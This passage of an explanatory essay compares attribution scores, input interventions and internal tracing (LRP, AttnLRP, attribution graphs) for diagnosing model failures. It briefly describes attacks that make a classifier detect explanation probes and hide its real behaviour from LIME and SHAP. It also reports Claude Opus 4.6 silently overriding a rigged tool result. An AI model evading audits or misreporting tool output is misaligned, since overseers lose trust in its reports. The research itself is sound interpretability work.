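A surprising score may be the fault of the scoring method rather than the model, so supporters of scoring have also tested the scores by changing the input. Mudrakarta and colleagues present their changes to the questions as a validation of integrated gradients, because the answers changed when they altered high-scoring words but not when they altered low-scoring ones. Phrases built from high-scoring words also hurt the model's performance much more than phrases built from low-scoring words, as one would expect if the scores were informative. A similar test supported the scores for the horse classifier, whose decision changed with the tag.

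The comparison between phrases is flawed because the harmful ones were mostly longer (four to six words in the image test, against two to four for the harmless ones), and a longer interruption might do more damage whatever words it contains. But length cannot easily explain the whole difference. "Answer this for me" and "in not many words" both have four words, yet the image system scored 49.8 per cent with the first and 32.5 per cent with the second.

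Sundararajan and Taly worked on both the 2017 and the 2018 papers, and their view of tests that alter the input seems to have changed. In 2017 they warned that a model's output may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. In 2018 they used altered inputs to support their scores. The two positions conflict less when the aim is to find faults in the model. A system that fails because someone wrote "in not many words" before a question has a real weakness, whether it overweights "not" or just handles unfamiliar openings badly. The test gives weaker evidence about which of these is the cause, and it doesn't confirm the scores of words that nobody changed.

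## The case for changing the input and watching the output

An attribution score divides up an output the model has already produced, while an intervention changes the input and records the new output. Pfungst's blinders were an intervention, and so was pasting the source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. Supporters of this approach argue that only interventions show what a model depends on, because depending on part of the input means giving a different output when that part changes.

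Changing the input and watching the output requires no access to the weights, and it shows whether the output would change if a particular part of the input were different. In the toy example, anyone who can query the faulty model can check that removing "not" raises its output by 0.1, whereas no single removal corresponds to the word's Shapley value of −0.05. Repeated queries can provably outperform attribution scores for some questions about a model's behaviour.

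Feature importance scores already depend on comparing a model's outputs before and after a change to its input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a feature can only be important relative to an altered input in which something else takes its place. LIME also alters the input, by masking words at random, but it condenses the results into one number per word. Reporting each change with its effect avoids that loss of detail.

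### Stripping an input to what suffices

One way to intervene is to remove as much of the input as possible without losing the answer. The remainder is a minimal sufficient input, a small part that is enough by itself to make the model give the same answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for such parts in photographs as follows:

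1. Choose a confidence threshold, such as 99 per cent, for the class that the model predicted.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and find the one whose loss reduces the confidence least.
3. Mask that pixel permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until masking anything more would take the confidence below the threshold.

The same search works on the toy request "do not delete the files today", with a threshold of 0.8. Removing "not" raises the faulty model's score to 0.9, so the search removes "not" first. Removing "today" then brings the score back to 0.8, and "delete" remains. The model gives its full score for deletion without "not", the word that forbids it.

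Carter and colleagues applied the search to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and to three types of neural network common at the time. On average, less than 5 per cent of an image was enough for the networks to reach 99 per cent confidence. They then kept 5 per cent of the pixels in every test image and compared the networks' accuracy on these reduced images with their accuracy on the full ones.

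| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the stripped images were right 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for people looking at full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for this fault, in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. It is a form of overweighting and, like reliance on the source tags, does not show up in test accuracy.

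To check that the patterns were real, the researchers trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks reached 92.5 to 95.0 per cent accuracy on test images stripped in the same way, compared with 50 to 54 per cent for networks trained on random pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dataset itself contains the misleading signals. But the original network chose the pixels to suit its own prediction, and the retraining test does not rule out that their arrangement reveals the class, even if the pixels would not otherwise do so.

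Results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are easier to interpret. The network Inception v3 needed 9.1 per cent of an image on average to be at least 90 per cent confident. The sufficient pixels for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, while those for traffic lights and street signs lay in the sky. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes how a developer could check a model's safety by finding the smallest input it classifies as a stop sign. If that input is a tree branch, a self-driving car may stop where it shouldn't.

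Where the sufficient pixels lie is less certain than how few are needed. ImageNet images were too large for the original search, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose many pixels at once, which requires access to the model's weights. The sufficient pixels clustered along the images' borders. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search also favoured the borders, but the original search found different pixels that were just as sufficient. An image can have many sufficient sets of pixels, and the search procedure influences which one is found.

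It also influences the size of the pixel set. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured minimal pixel sets in 15 ImageNet models with a search that only queries the model. Inception v3 needed 23.9 per cent of the image, although the pixels only had to preserve its top answer, not its confidence. Carter and colleagues set a harder condition, yet their result was less than half as large. They also found smaller sufficient sets for misclassified images, while Kelly and colleagues found sets that were larger by 2.6 per cent of the image on average. The size of the set is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

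Kelly and colleagues confirmed that some newer models need very little of an image. EVA Giant, with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4 per cent. They suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, but that it may also reflect how well a model copes with masked images. The second explanation is plausible for EVA, since its developers trained it partly on masked images.

### The smallest edit that changes the answer

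A counterfactual edit is the smallest realistic change to the input that gives a different answer, in contrast to removing input while preserving the answer. Suppose that both toy models delete the files if their score is above 0.5. Changing "not" to "now" raises the correct reader's score from 0 to 0.8, so its decision flips. The same edit raises the faulty model's score from 0.8 to 0.9, so it deletes the files either way. To change its decision, the investigator has to replace "delete", which lowers the score to 0.1. The edits show which word each model's decision depends on.

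For real inputs, a program has to find the edits. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, developed a method for classifiers that take an image together with text, such as an X-ray and a radiologist's notes. Counterfactual Modality Attribution measures whether the image or the text decided the answer:

1. One generative model proposes changes to the image, and another proposes changes to the text. The classifier's own probabilities steer the search towards changes that make its original answer less likely.
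2. The program keeps edits that change the answer, provided that the new answer survives when it adds noise to the edited image and reconstructs it.
3. It runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited image and text, and records the log-odds of the original answer each time. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it.
4. It calculates separate contributions for the image, the text and their interaction.

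If v(I) is the log-odds with the original image and edited text, v(T) with the original text and edited image, v(IT) with both originals and v(0) with both edited, the contributions are:

- image = v(I) − v(0)
- text = v(T) − v(0)
- interaction = v(IT) − v(I) − v(T) + v(0)

Suppose the log-odds are 4 with the original image and text, 2.5 with only the original image, −1 with only the original text and −2 with neither. The image then contributes 4.5, the text 1 and the interaction 0.5. These add up to 6, the whole difference in log-odds between the original input and the one with both parts edited.

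The image may contain the real evidence, so a large contribution from it isn't necessarily a fault. The program compares each input's three contributions with those of a reference group and flags unusual combinations for a person to review. At a review threshold of 0.10, it flags an input if roughly a tenth or less of the reference group was at least as unusual.

Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with planted shortcuts. In a set of handwritten digits paired with text records, a small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2 per cent of inputs, and a line beginning "Site:" revealed the answer in another 2 per cent. In a set of X-ray studies, a hospital marker on the image indicated an abnormal result in 6 per cent of studies. Of the shortcut cases, the researchers kept only those in which the classifier had followed the shortcut against the other evidence.

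| Inputs | Flagged at 0.05 | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, image shortcut | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text shortcut | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| X-rays, image shortcut | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

The groups were tiny, with at most 15 inputs each for digits and 10 for X-rays. There were no false alarms among 25 clean inputs, but the true rate could still be about one in ten. The shortcuts were also rare, which suits a method that looks for unusual cases. If most of the reference group followed the same shortcut, it would look normal.

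Detection may not have depended on the edits. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates the image, the text and their interaction but does not produce edits, detected the shortcuts almost equally well. The edits were clearly better at locating the shortcut. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the edited region overlapped with the planted image marker by 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, while the best alternative scored 0.56 and 0.15. In one example the classifier labeled a 7 as a 0, and removing the corner marker corrected the error. Edits like this give a reviewer something concrete to check, but each input takes 45 to 71 seconds of computing.

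The method also works on a commercial model if the provider reveals the probability of each answer. Hasić and colleagues gave 47 dermatology cases to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash. The text's average share of the total contribution rose from 29.8 per cent for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7 per cent for the longest. One would expect this rise if longer descriptions contain more evidence, but nobody knows the correct shares for these cases.

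### Hiding a whole concept

People usually suspect a model of relying on something like a smile or a necktie, not on particular pixels. Hide and Seek, a method from Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, measures the effect of removing such a concept from images:

1. The user names a concept, such as "smiling".
2. A separate model that relates images to text picks the 50 images in a collection that best match the concept.
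3. The same model scores small square patches of each image by how well they match. Patches more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean count as the concept, which is about 7 per cent of them.
4. The program hides those patches, choosing among seven fills such as blur, black and noise. It uses whichever removes most of the concept according to the image-text model.
5. It runs the model under investigation on both versions and subtracts the second output from the first.

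The concept's overall score is the average difference over the 50 images divided by the standard deviation of those differences. This division lowers the score of concepts whose effect varies widely between images.

Tokas and colleagues compared these scores with the effect of hiding regions marked by human annotators or a separate segmentation program. For one classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the rank correlation was 0.615, compared with 0.319 for TCAV, an established method that needs access to the model's weights. For COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, the correlations were 0.315 for Hide and Seek and 0.030 for TCAV. But the comparison favours Hide and Seek, because the benchmark also involves hiding regions and measuring the change.

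The researchers acknowledged this problem and ran a separate test with a planted shortcut. They added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images, and trained a classifier at each of 11 levels. The more a classifier relied on the block, the more accuracy it lost on images without one. If Hide and Seek works, its scores for real concepts should fall with that accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was statistically significant.

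Hide and Seek thus tracked the growing reliance on the shortcut, but only indirectly, because it scored 26 facial features and 103 scene concepts but not the coloured block. An investigator would have learned that the real concepts were losing influence, but not what had replaced them.

The method needs only an output that can change, so it also works on models that write captions. Tokas and colleagues hid objects in photographs of people and measured how the balance of male and female words in the captions shifted. In nine of ten models, ties were among the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards male words, and in seven, cakes were among the 20 that pushed them most strongly towards female words.

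However, hiding a region removes everything in it. Covering a smile also covers any lipstick or moustache, so a classifier that becomes less sure of someone's sex may not have been using the smile. The method also cannot hide a property of the whole picture, such as its lighting, a limitation Ribeiro and colleagues noted for LIME.

### Inputs the model never saw

The most common objection to this approach, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that altered inputs are unlike the training data. A model's response to a photograph with 95 per cent of its pixels masked may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when patches unrelated to the tumour were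 masked, although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". A tester who didn't account for this bias would conclude that the irrelevant patches were evidence of a tumour.

Hase and colleagues make the objection more precise. They accept that replacing part of the input caused a particular model's output to change, but they question what the change means. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester replaces a word with a placeholder that never occurred in training. No training example shaped the model's response to the placeholder, so that response depends on accidents such as the random numbers the model started with. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but this explanation partly reflects those accidents.

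The objection weakens the overinterpretation results. The CIFAR-10 networks did no better than chance when shown only randomly chosen pixels, so they perform poorly on masked images in general, and the search found rare exceptions among an enormous number of possible masks. The selected pixels are enough for a confident answer, but this doesn't show that the networks rely on them when they see the whole image.

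Investigators can respond by making the altered inputs more natural, training the model to handle them or correcting its outputs. Counterfactual Modality Attribution makes the inputs more natural by filling the gap with plausible content instead of a mask. Hase and colleagues found that some ways of replacing words disturb a model less than others. But a generative model can introduce new oddities, and Hasić and colleagues concede that their checks do not guarantee that an edited X-ray makes medical sense.

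Hase and colleagues got better results by training the model on altered inputs. They added a second copy of every training text with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed. The resulting models were much more robust to missing words and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average across six datasets. Carter and colleagues trained networks on images with a random fifth of the pixels missing. Those networks needed larger sufficient sets, and their accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 5 to 6 points. Training on altered inputs is a good option for developers, but it produces a different model, so it can't explain the behaviour of one already in use.

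Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs without changing the model, by fitting a linear formula that adjusts the class scores on masked inputs so that the predictions match those on the complete inputs. The formula requires only the model's output scores, and on medical images, text and tables it often did as well as retraining. It may hide some of the model's real dependence on the masked parts, because it treats every change caused by masking as an error. This risk is limited because the same formula applies to all inputs, so it can mainly remove an overall bias such as the one towards "healthy".

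How much it matters that edited inputs can be unrealistic depends on the edit. Changing "not" to "now" produces a slightly odd sentence, while deleting 19 words out of 20 produces something nobody would type. A tester can check for this problem by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking. If the proportions shift sharply, the masking itself is affecting the predictions.

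### Too many combinations

Testing one part of the input at a time misses parts that can substitute for each other, but testing every combination is as impractical as computing exact Shapley values. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 subsets of words. Kelly and colleagues note that finding an exact minimal set of pixels is intractable in general.

Practical methods search selectively. The program that Kelly and colleagues used divides an image into four parts, tests combinations of them, and subdivides only the parts that help preserve the model's answer. After 20 runs from different starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image until the original answer returns. The resulting set of pixels is always sufficient to produce that answer, though not necessarily the smallest possible.

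For text, Hase and colleagues compared search methods with LIME, integrated gradients and other established techniques, giving each the same computing budget. They measured how much confidence the model kept when it saw only the selected words, and how much it lost without them. Only Parallel Local Search, which improves several candidate selections side by side, consistently beat random search on six datasets. It beat the next best method by up to 5.4 points on the first measure and 17 on the second. The comparison favours search because search directly optimises the measured quantity, but that quantity is the right one for someone who wants to know which few words are enough to produce an answer.

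### Knowing what to change

A more basic difficulty is that the tester has to think of the right change. A tester would hide a source tag only after suspecting that the model relied on it. Attribution scores can suggest changes to try, as the heatmaps of horses did, and so can the model's past mistakes.

Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, introduced a method that describes the conditions under which a model tends to be wrong. Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, developed a faster version:

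1. Run the model on data with known answers, and label each prediction right or wrong.
2. Train a second model to predict which ones are wrong, and keep the three features that help it most.
3. Fit a small decision tree to those features, and turn its best branch into a rule with at most two conditions.
4. Set aside the cases that the rule covers, and repeat until the rules cover about 60 per cent of the errors.

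One example is a model that predicts whether changes to Python software will conflict. Its errors were concentrated where developers had changed files in parallel and made more than one commit, or had added more than 23 lines. Rules for this dataset typically covered 62 per cent of the model's errors, and 34 per cent of the cases they flagged were errors. If a model is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, a group in which it is wrong a third of the time deserves attention. The new method found better rules for this dataset than the original did, and took less than two seconds instead of 32 minutes. Across 11 datasets, between 20 and 58 per cent of flagged cases were errors.

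Such rules have led to repairs. Eberlein and colleagues report that the original method traced many of one Facebook model's errors to long crash reports from iPhones, and that engineers reduced the errors by giving the model more features. In another Facebook system, the rules showed that the system relied on an outdated feature that added noise.

The method requires correct answers, which LIME does not. All 11 datasets were tables with ready-made features, and for photographs or free text, someone would first have to decide which features to measure. The method also finds rules by observation, without changing any inputs. Rules for a model that predicts deaths from heart failure picked out patients over 68 and those with signs of kidney trouble. The model may misread these records, or the outcome may simply be harder to predict for these patients. To find out which, an investigator could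 change only the age in a record and see whether the prediction moves more than it should.

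## The case for tracing the computation inside the model

Different faults can produce the same wrong output. For the toy request "do not delete the files today", a correct model gives deletion a score of 0, but each of the faulty models below gives it 0.8. The last has an internal bias towards deletion that does not come from any word in the request.

| Fault | Formula | Full request | Without "today" | Without "delete" |
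|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweights "not" | 0.8·delete | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Overweights "today" | 0.8·delete − 0.8·not·delete + 0.8·today | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Internal bias | 0.8 + 0.8·delete − 0.8·not·delete | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The main argument for looking inside a model is that its behaviour can leave the cause of a failure ambiguous. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that behavioural tests mostly show what fails and not why, because underweighting, overweighting and internal bias can look alike from outside.

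The toy models are easy to tell apart by changing the input, since removing "today" and then "delete" gives a different pair of scores for each. Real prompts allow far more changes. The agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied averaged 12,374 tokens (words or pieces of words), and nobody can test every combination of those. Changing a word is still the better first test when someone already suspects that word, because it is quick and direct. Tracing is more useful when there are thousands of candidates and no reason to suspect any particular one.

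### Why treat an open model as a black box?

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that people who have a model's weights have no compelling reason to treat the model as a black box.

Two attacks seemed to discredit attribution scores. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that detects altered inputs and passes them to an irrelevant model. LIME and SHAP both alter the input, so they describe the irrelevant model. Another attack adds a component that distorts the gradients without changing the outputs. Ju and colleagues reply that both attacks fail against an analyst who knows the model's structure.

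The argument does not help an outside auditor who can only send queries. Noticing an added component is also much easier than following the ordinary computation of a trained network, which takes special tools.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One of these tools is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps. It passes the model's output back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Each neuron, a single number computed by the network, gets a share of the output called its relevance. At each step, LRP divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

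In the basic rule, the relevance of neuron i is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the neuron's value, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The relevance in every layer adds up to the output score. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this as a conservation principle. It resembles the completeness of integrated gradients but applies at every layer, not only at the input.

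The faulty toy model from earlier sections, 0.8·delete − 0.1·not·delete + 0.1·today, outputs 0.8 for the full request. LRP first divides this output into the contributions of the three terms, which are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.1. The second term is a product of "not" and "delete", and a common rule for products splits its −0.1 equally between the two words. "Delete" therefore gets 0.75, "not" gets −0.05 and "today" gets 0.1, the same as their Shapley values.

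LRP takes far less computation than removing words one at a time, because it needs only one backward pass through the network, however long the prompt is. It also scores every neuron along the way, so an investigator can stop at an inner layer to see which parts of the model mattered, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did to rank components of a translation model.

### Adapting the method to transformers

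Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose design makes relevance harder to trace. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token and updates it layer by layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of computation. Some layers process information at one position in the text, while attention layers move it between positions. An attention layer calculates a weight for each position it can draw on, then mixes the information from those positions according to the weights.

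In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that gradients fail to identify which inputs contributed to a transformer's prediction. They attributed this mainly to the attention layers and the steps that rescale hidden states. Their version of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, so relevance flows back through the information the layer moved, but not through the calculation that determined where that information came from.

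Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to include that calculation. They derived a rule for each awkward operation:

- When the model multiplies an attention weight by a piece of information, each receives half of the relevance.
- The softmax function turns raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A raw score x with weight s receives x × (R − s × ΣR), where R is the relevance of its own weight and ΣR is the total for all the weights.
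- Relevance passes unchanged through the rescaling steps. A standard linear approximation would lose about 99 per cent of it there.

The softmax rule lets some relevance disappear. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax produces equal weights even when every raw score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. AttnLRP therefore does not strictly conserve relevance, and its scores may not add up exactly to the model's output.

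Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing tokens in order, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. If the scores are good, the model's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two confidence curves for Llama 2-7B, an open-weight language model. Random scores give an area of roughly zero.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia text |
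|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP has a clear lead, but the ranking may depend on the test. Ju and colleagues compared three other attribution methods and could make any of them come out best by altering the input differently. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP with the effect of removing each word on its own. CP-LRP's scores matched that effect more closely in BERT, an older language model.

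You et al. also found a mathematical flaw in AttnLRP's rule for products. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the numbers receive relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24 in either case. The rule therefore breaks the requirement from Sundararajan et al. that networks with identical outputs should get identical scores. A score that changes with the order of multiplication is hard to interpret as the importance of a word, although some dependence on the route is acceptable when the goal is to trace the computation.

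*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions of LRP for transformers also overlook positional encoding, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text, and so lose the relevance that should go to word order.

The best evidence that these inner scores are meaningful comes from changing the parts they identify. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model, Phi-1.5, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 as particularly relevant, and the texts that activated it most were about cold. When the researchers switched it off and amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The result shows that the neurons can steer the output, but it is weaker evidence that the first neuron produced "Arctic", because the researchers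 strongly amplified the second neuron at the same time.

### Contrastive attribution

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and higher logits become higher probabilities. An attribution method can explain the logit of the token that the model chose, but much of that logit may reflect things that support many tokens equally, such as grammar. Contrastive attribution explains the gap between the wrong token and a correct alternative:

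Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(alternative)

LRP then passes Δℓ back to the prompt. Words that favoured the wrong token get positive scores, and words that favoured the alternative get negative ones. Anything that raised both logits equally cancels out. A Δℓ of 1 means that the wrong token was about 2.7 times as probable as the alternative.

Suppose a model answers "Madrid" when asked which city is *not* the capital of Spain, and the investigator compares "Madrid" with "Lisbon". The word "city" supports both answers, so its score should be near zero. "Not" favors "Lisbon", so its score should be clearly negative. If "not" scores near zero, the model has underweighted it. A large positive score for an irrelevant word would indicate overweighting.

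### Attribution graphs and activation patching

Scores for the words of a prompt don't show what happened between the prompt and the answer. An attribution graph maps how influence passes from the input tokens through the model's layers to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed the technique on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The points in their graphs are features, patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers find these features by training an additional network on the model's activations. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to explain why attention layers draw on one position rather than another.

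The technique has moved from research into safety testing. In a system card, the report published alongside a new model, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the methods it tried for investigating the model's behaviour.

A short, readable graph of a model's computation can predict the right answer and still omit much of what the model does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a graph with only six components that predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown", and it also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But the graph failed a stress test that searched for the most damaging settings of the parts it left out. A more robust graph for the same sentence needed 150 components. Even a graph with 160 components for "The prince lost his crown" was incomplete, since the probability of "his" fell from 0.512 to 0.383 under a similar test.

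Activation patching tests a suspected step directly. The investigator runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request about deleting files with and without "not". They then copy the activations at one point from the first run into the second and check whether the output changes. If copying a hidden state from the run with "not" makes the model less likely to delete the files, that state carries some of the word's influence. Repeating this at each layer can show where the influence fades. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that patching gives strong control over cause and effect, but note that a suitable pair of prompts is often hard to construct for a real failure.

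### Inputs taken in the wrong sense

Unlike a single score, features could in principle reveal that a model has read a word in the wrong sense. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to sort the features in a graph into groups. Its instructions cover words with an "alternate sense", one that does not fit the prompt. If a question were about a river and the financial features for "bank" dominated the graph, that would be direct evidence of such a misreading.

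A well-documented case from 2026 involves the meaning of a whole message rather than a single word. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by translating the model's activations into words. They train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions earn a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

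When the model replied to one message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the writer as someone whose first language was really Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

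The descriptions often include false details about the text, so they are not reliable enough to settle the matter alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them more accurate on broad themes than on specifics, and more accurate when a claim recurred over several tokens. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English without translating the responses, and they later found stronger evidence, examples of such prompts in the training data. These examples would teach a model to look for signs of a writer's "real" language.

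The same researchers used an attribution graph to examine a tool result that Claude Opus 4.6 underweighted. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Nobody could tell from the output alone whether the tool's result had no influence or too little. According to the graph, the result did have some influence, through a feature for "ends in 92", but a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed it. The second feature came from an answer the model had already computed while reading the question.

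### Failures on four benchmarks

These investigations examined a few selected cases. Tan and colleagues tried tracing with AttnLRP and contrastive attribution on failures from standard benchmarks. They used models from Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. A failure was usable, or "clean", if they could find both the first wrong token and a suitable alternative.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Clean | Average prompt |
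|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 tokens |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 tokens |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 tokens |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 tokens |

#### Choosing the tokens

Tan and colleagues asked four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to identify the first wrong token in each answer, meaning the point where it first left a correct path. People then checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and chose tokens within three of each other in 87 to 89 per cent.

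They chose the alternative as follows:

1. Look through the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that position, and take the highest-ranked one that would lead to a better answer.
2. If there is none, look through the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model.
3. If that fails too, choose a suitable token by hand.
4. Keep the pair only if inserting the alternative puts the model back on a correct path and the logit gap is greater than 1.

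The last step excluded many failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers could not find a valid alternative in about two-thirds of cases. On EvalPlus, the more common problem was identifying the first wrong token. The study therefore covers only failures that one different token would have repaired, which are probably the easiest to explain. Tan and colleagues leave errors that build up over many steps to future work.

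The number of usable failures is also unclear. The rates in the table imply about 145 across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but an appendix gives 57 for the same benchmarks. The choice of alternative seems to have a limited effect. When the researchers tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, an average of about 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the wrong token stayed the same.

#### The ignored commas

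One IFEval prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and said "You are not allowed to use any commas". Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Tan and colleagues compared the comma with the word "and". In a model that followed the instruction, the word "commas" in the prompt should have a negative score, because it is a reason to avoid the comma. Its score was not negative in Qwen3-0.6B, but it was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B. They classify the smaller model's error as underweighting.

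The larger model provides a correct reading for comparison in the toy example, which makes the diagnosis more convincing than a score from one model alone. But in the study's appendix, the researchers praise AttnLRP for assigning high importance to "commas" and "not allowed" in the same case, which complicates the diagnosis. Both descriptions could be right if "commas" had a large *positive* score, meaning that the mention of commas made the model more likely to write one. The problem would then be how the model handled "not allowed", as in the negation errors described earlier, and "ignored" would be the wrong word for it.

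#### What the scores explained

Two of the researchers examined the heatmaps and graphs by hand and judged that scores for the input tokens could explain most of the clean failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 after writing "1.4", and it ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1. No word in the prompt accounts for such an error. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it may require tracing individual neurons, whereas their graphs treat each hidden state as a single unit.

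Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 IFEval failures, the researchers attributed 70 per cent to underweighting alone, 5 per cent to overweighting alone and 25 per cent to both. Overweighting was more common on EvalPlus and GAIA2 than on IFEval. In one EvalPlus task, the model had to list the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*, given in either order. It started the range at *a* instead of the smaller number, so its program would fail whenever *a* was larger. According to the scores, the model put much more weight than Qwen3-8B on the "(a" in the function's first line.

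These classifications depend heavily on judgement. When the two researchers first labelled the patterns separately, they agreed on 39 per cent of IFEval cases, 40 per cent of MATH cases and 58 per cent of EvalPlus cases. With three possible labels, random choices would agree about a third of the time. After they discussed their definitions, agreement rose to 83 per cent, but the published figure covers only 24 EvalPlus cases. It is plausible that underweighting is prevalent, but the finding needs to be replicated with firmer criteria.

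#### A failure that only the graph explained

Another prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The instruction to repeat began with the word "First". Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets, as though the instruction were also part of the text to copy.

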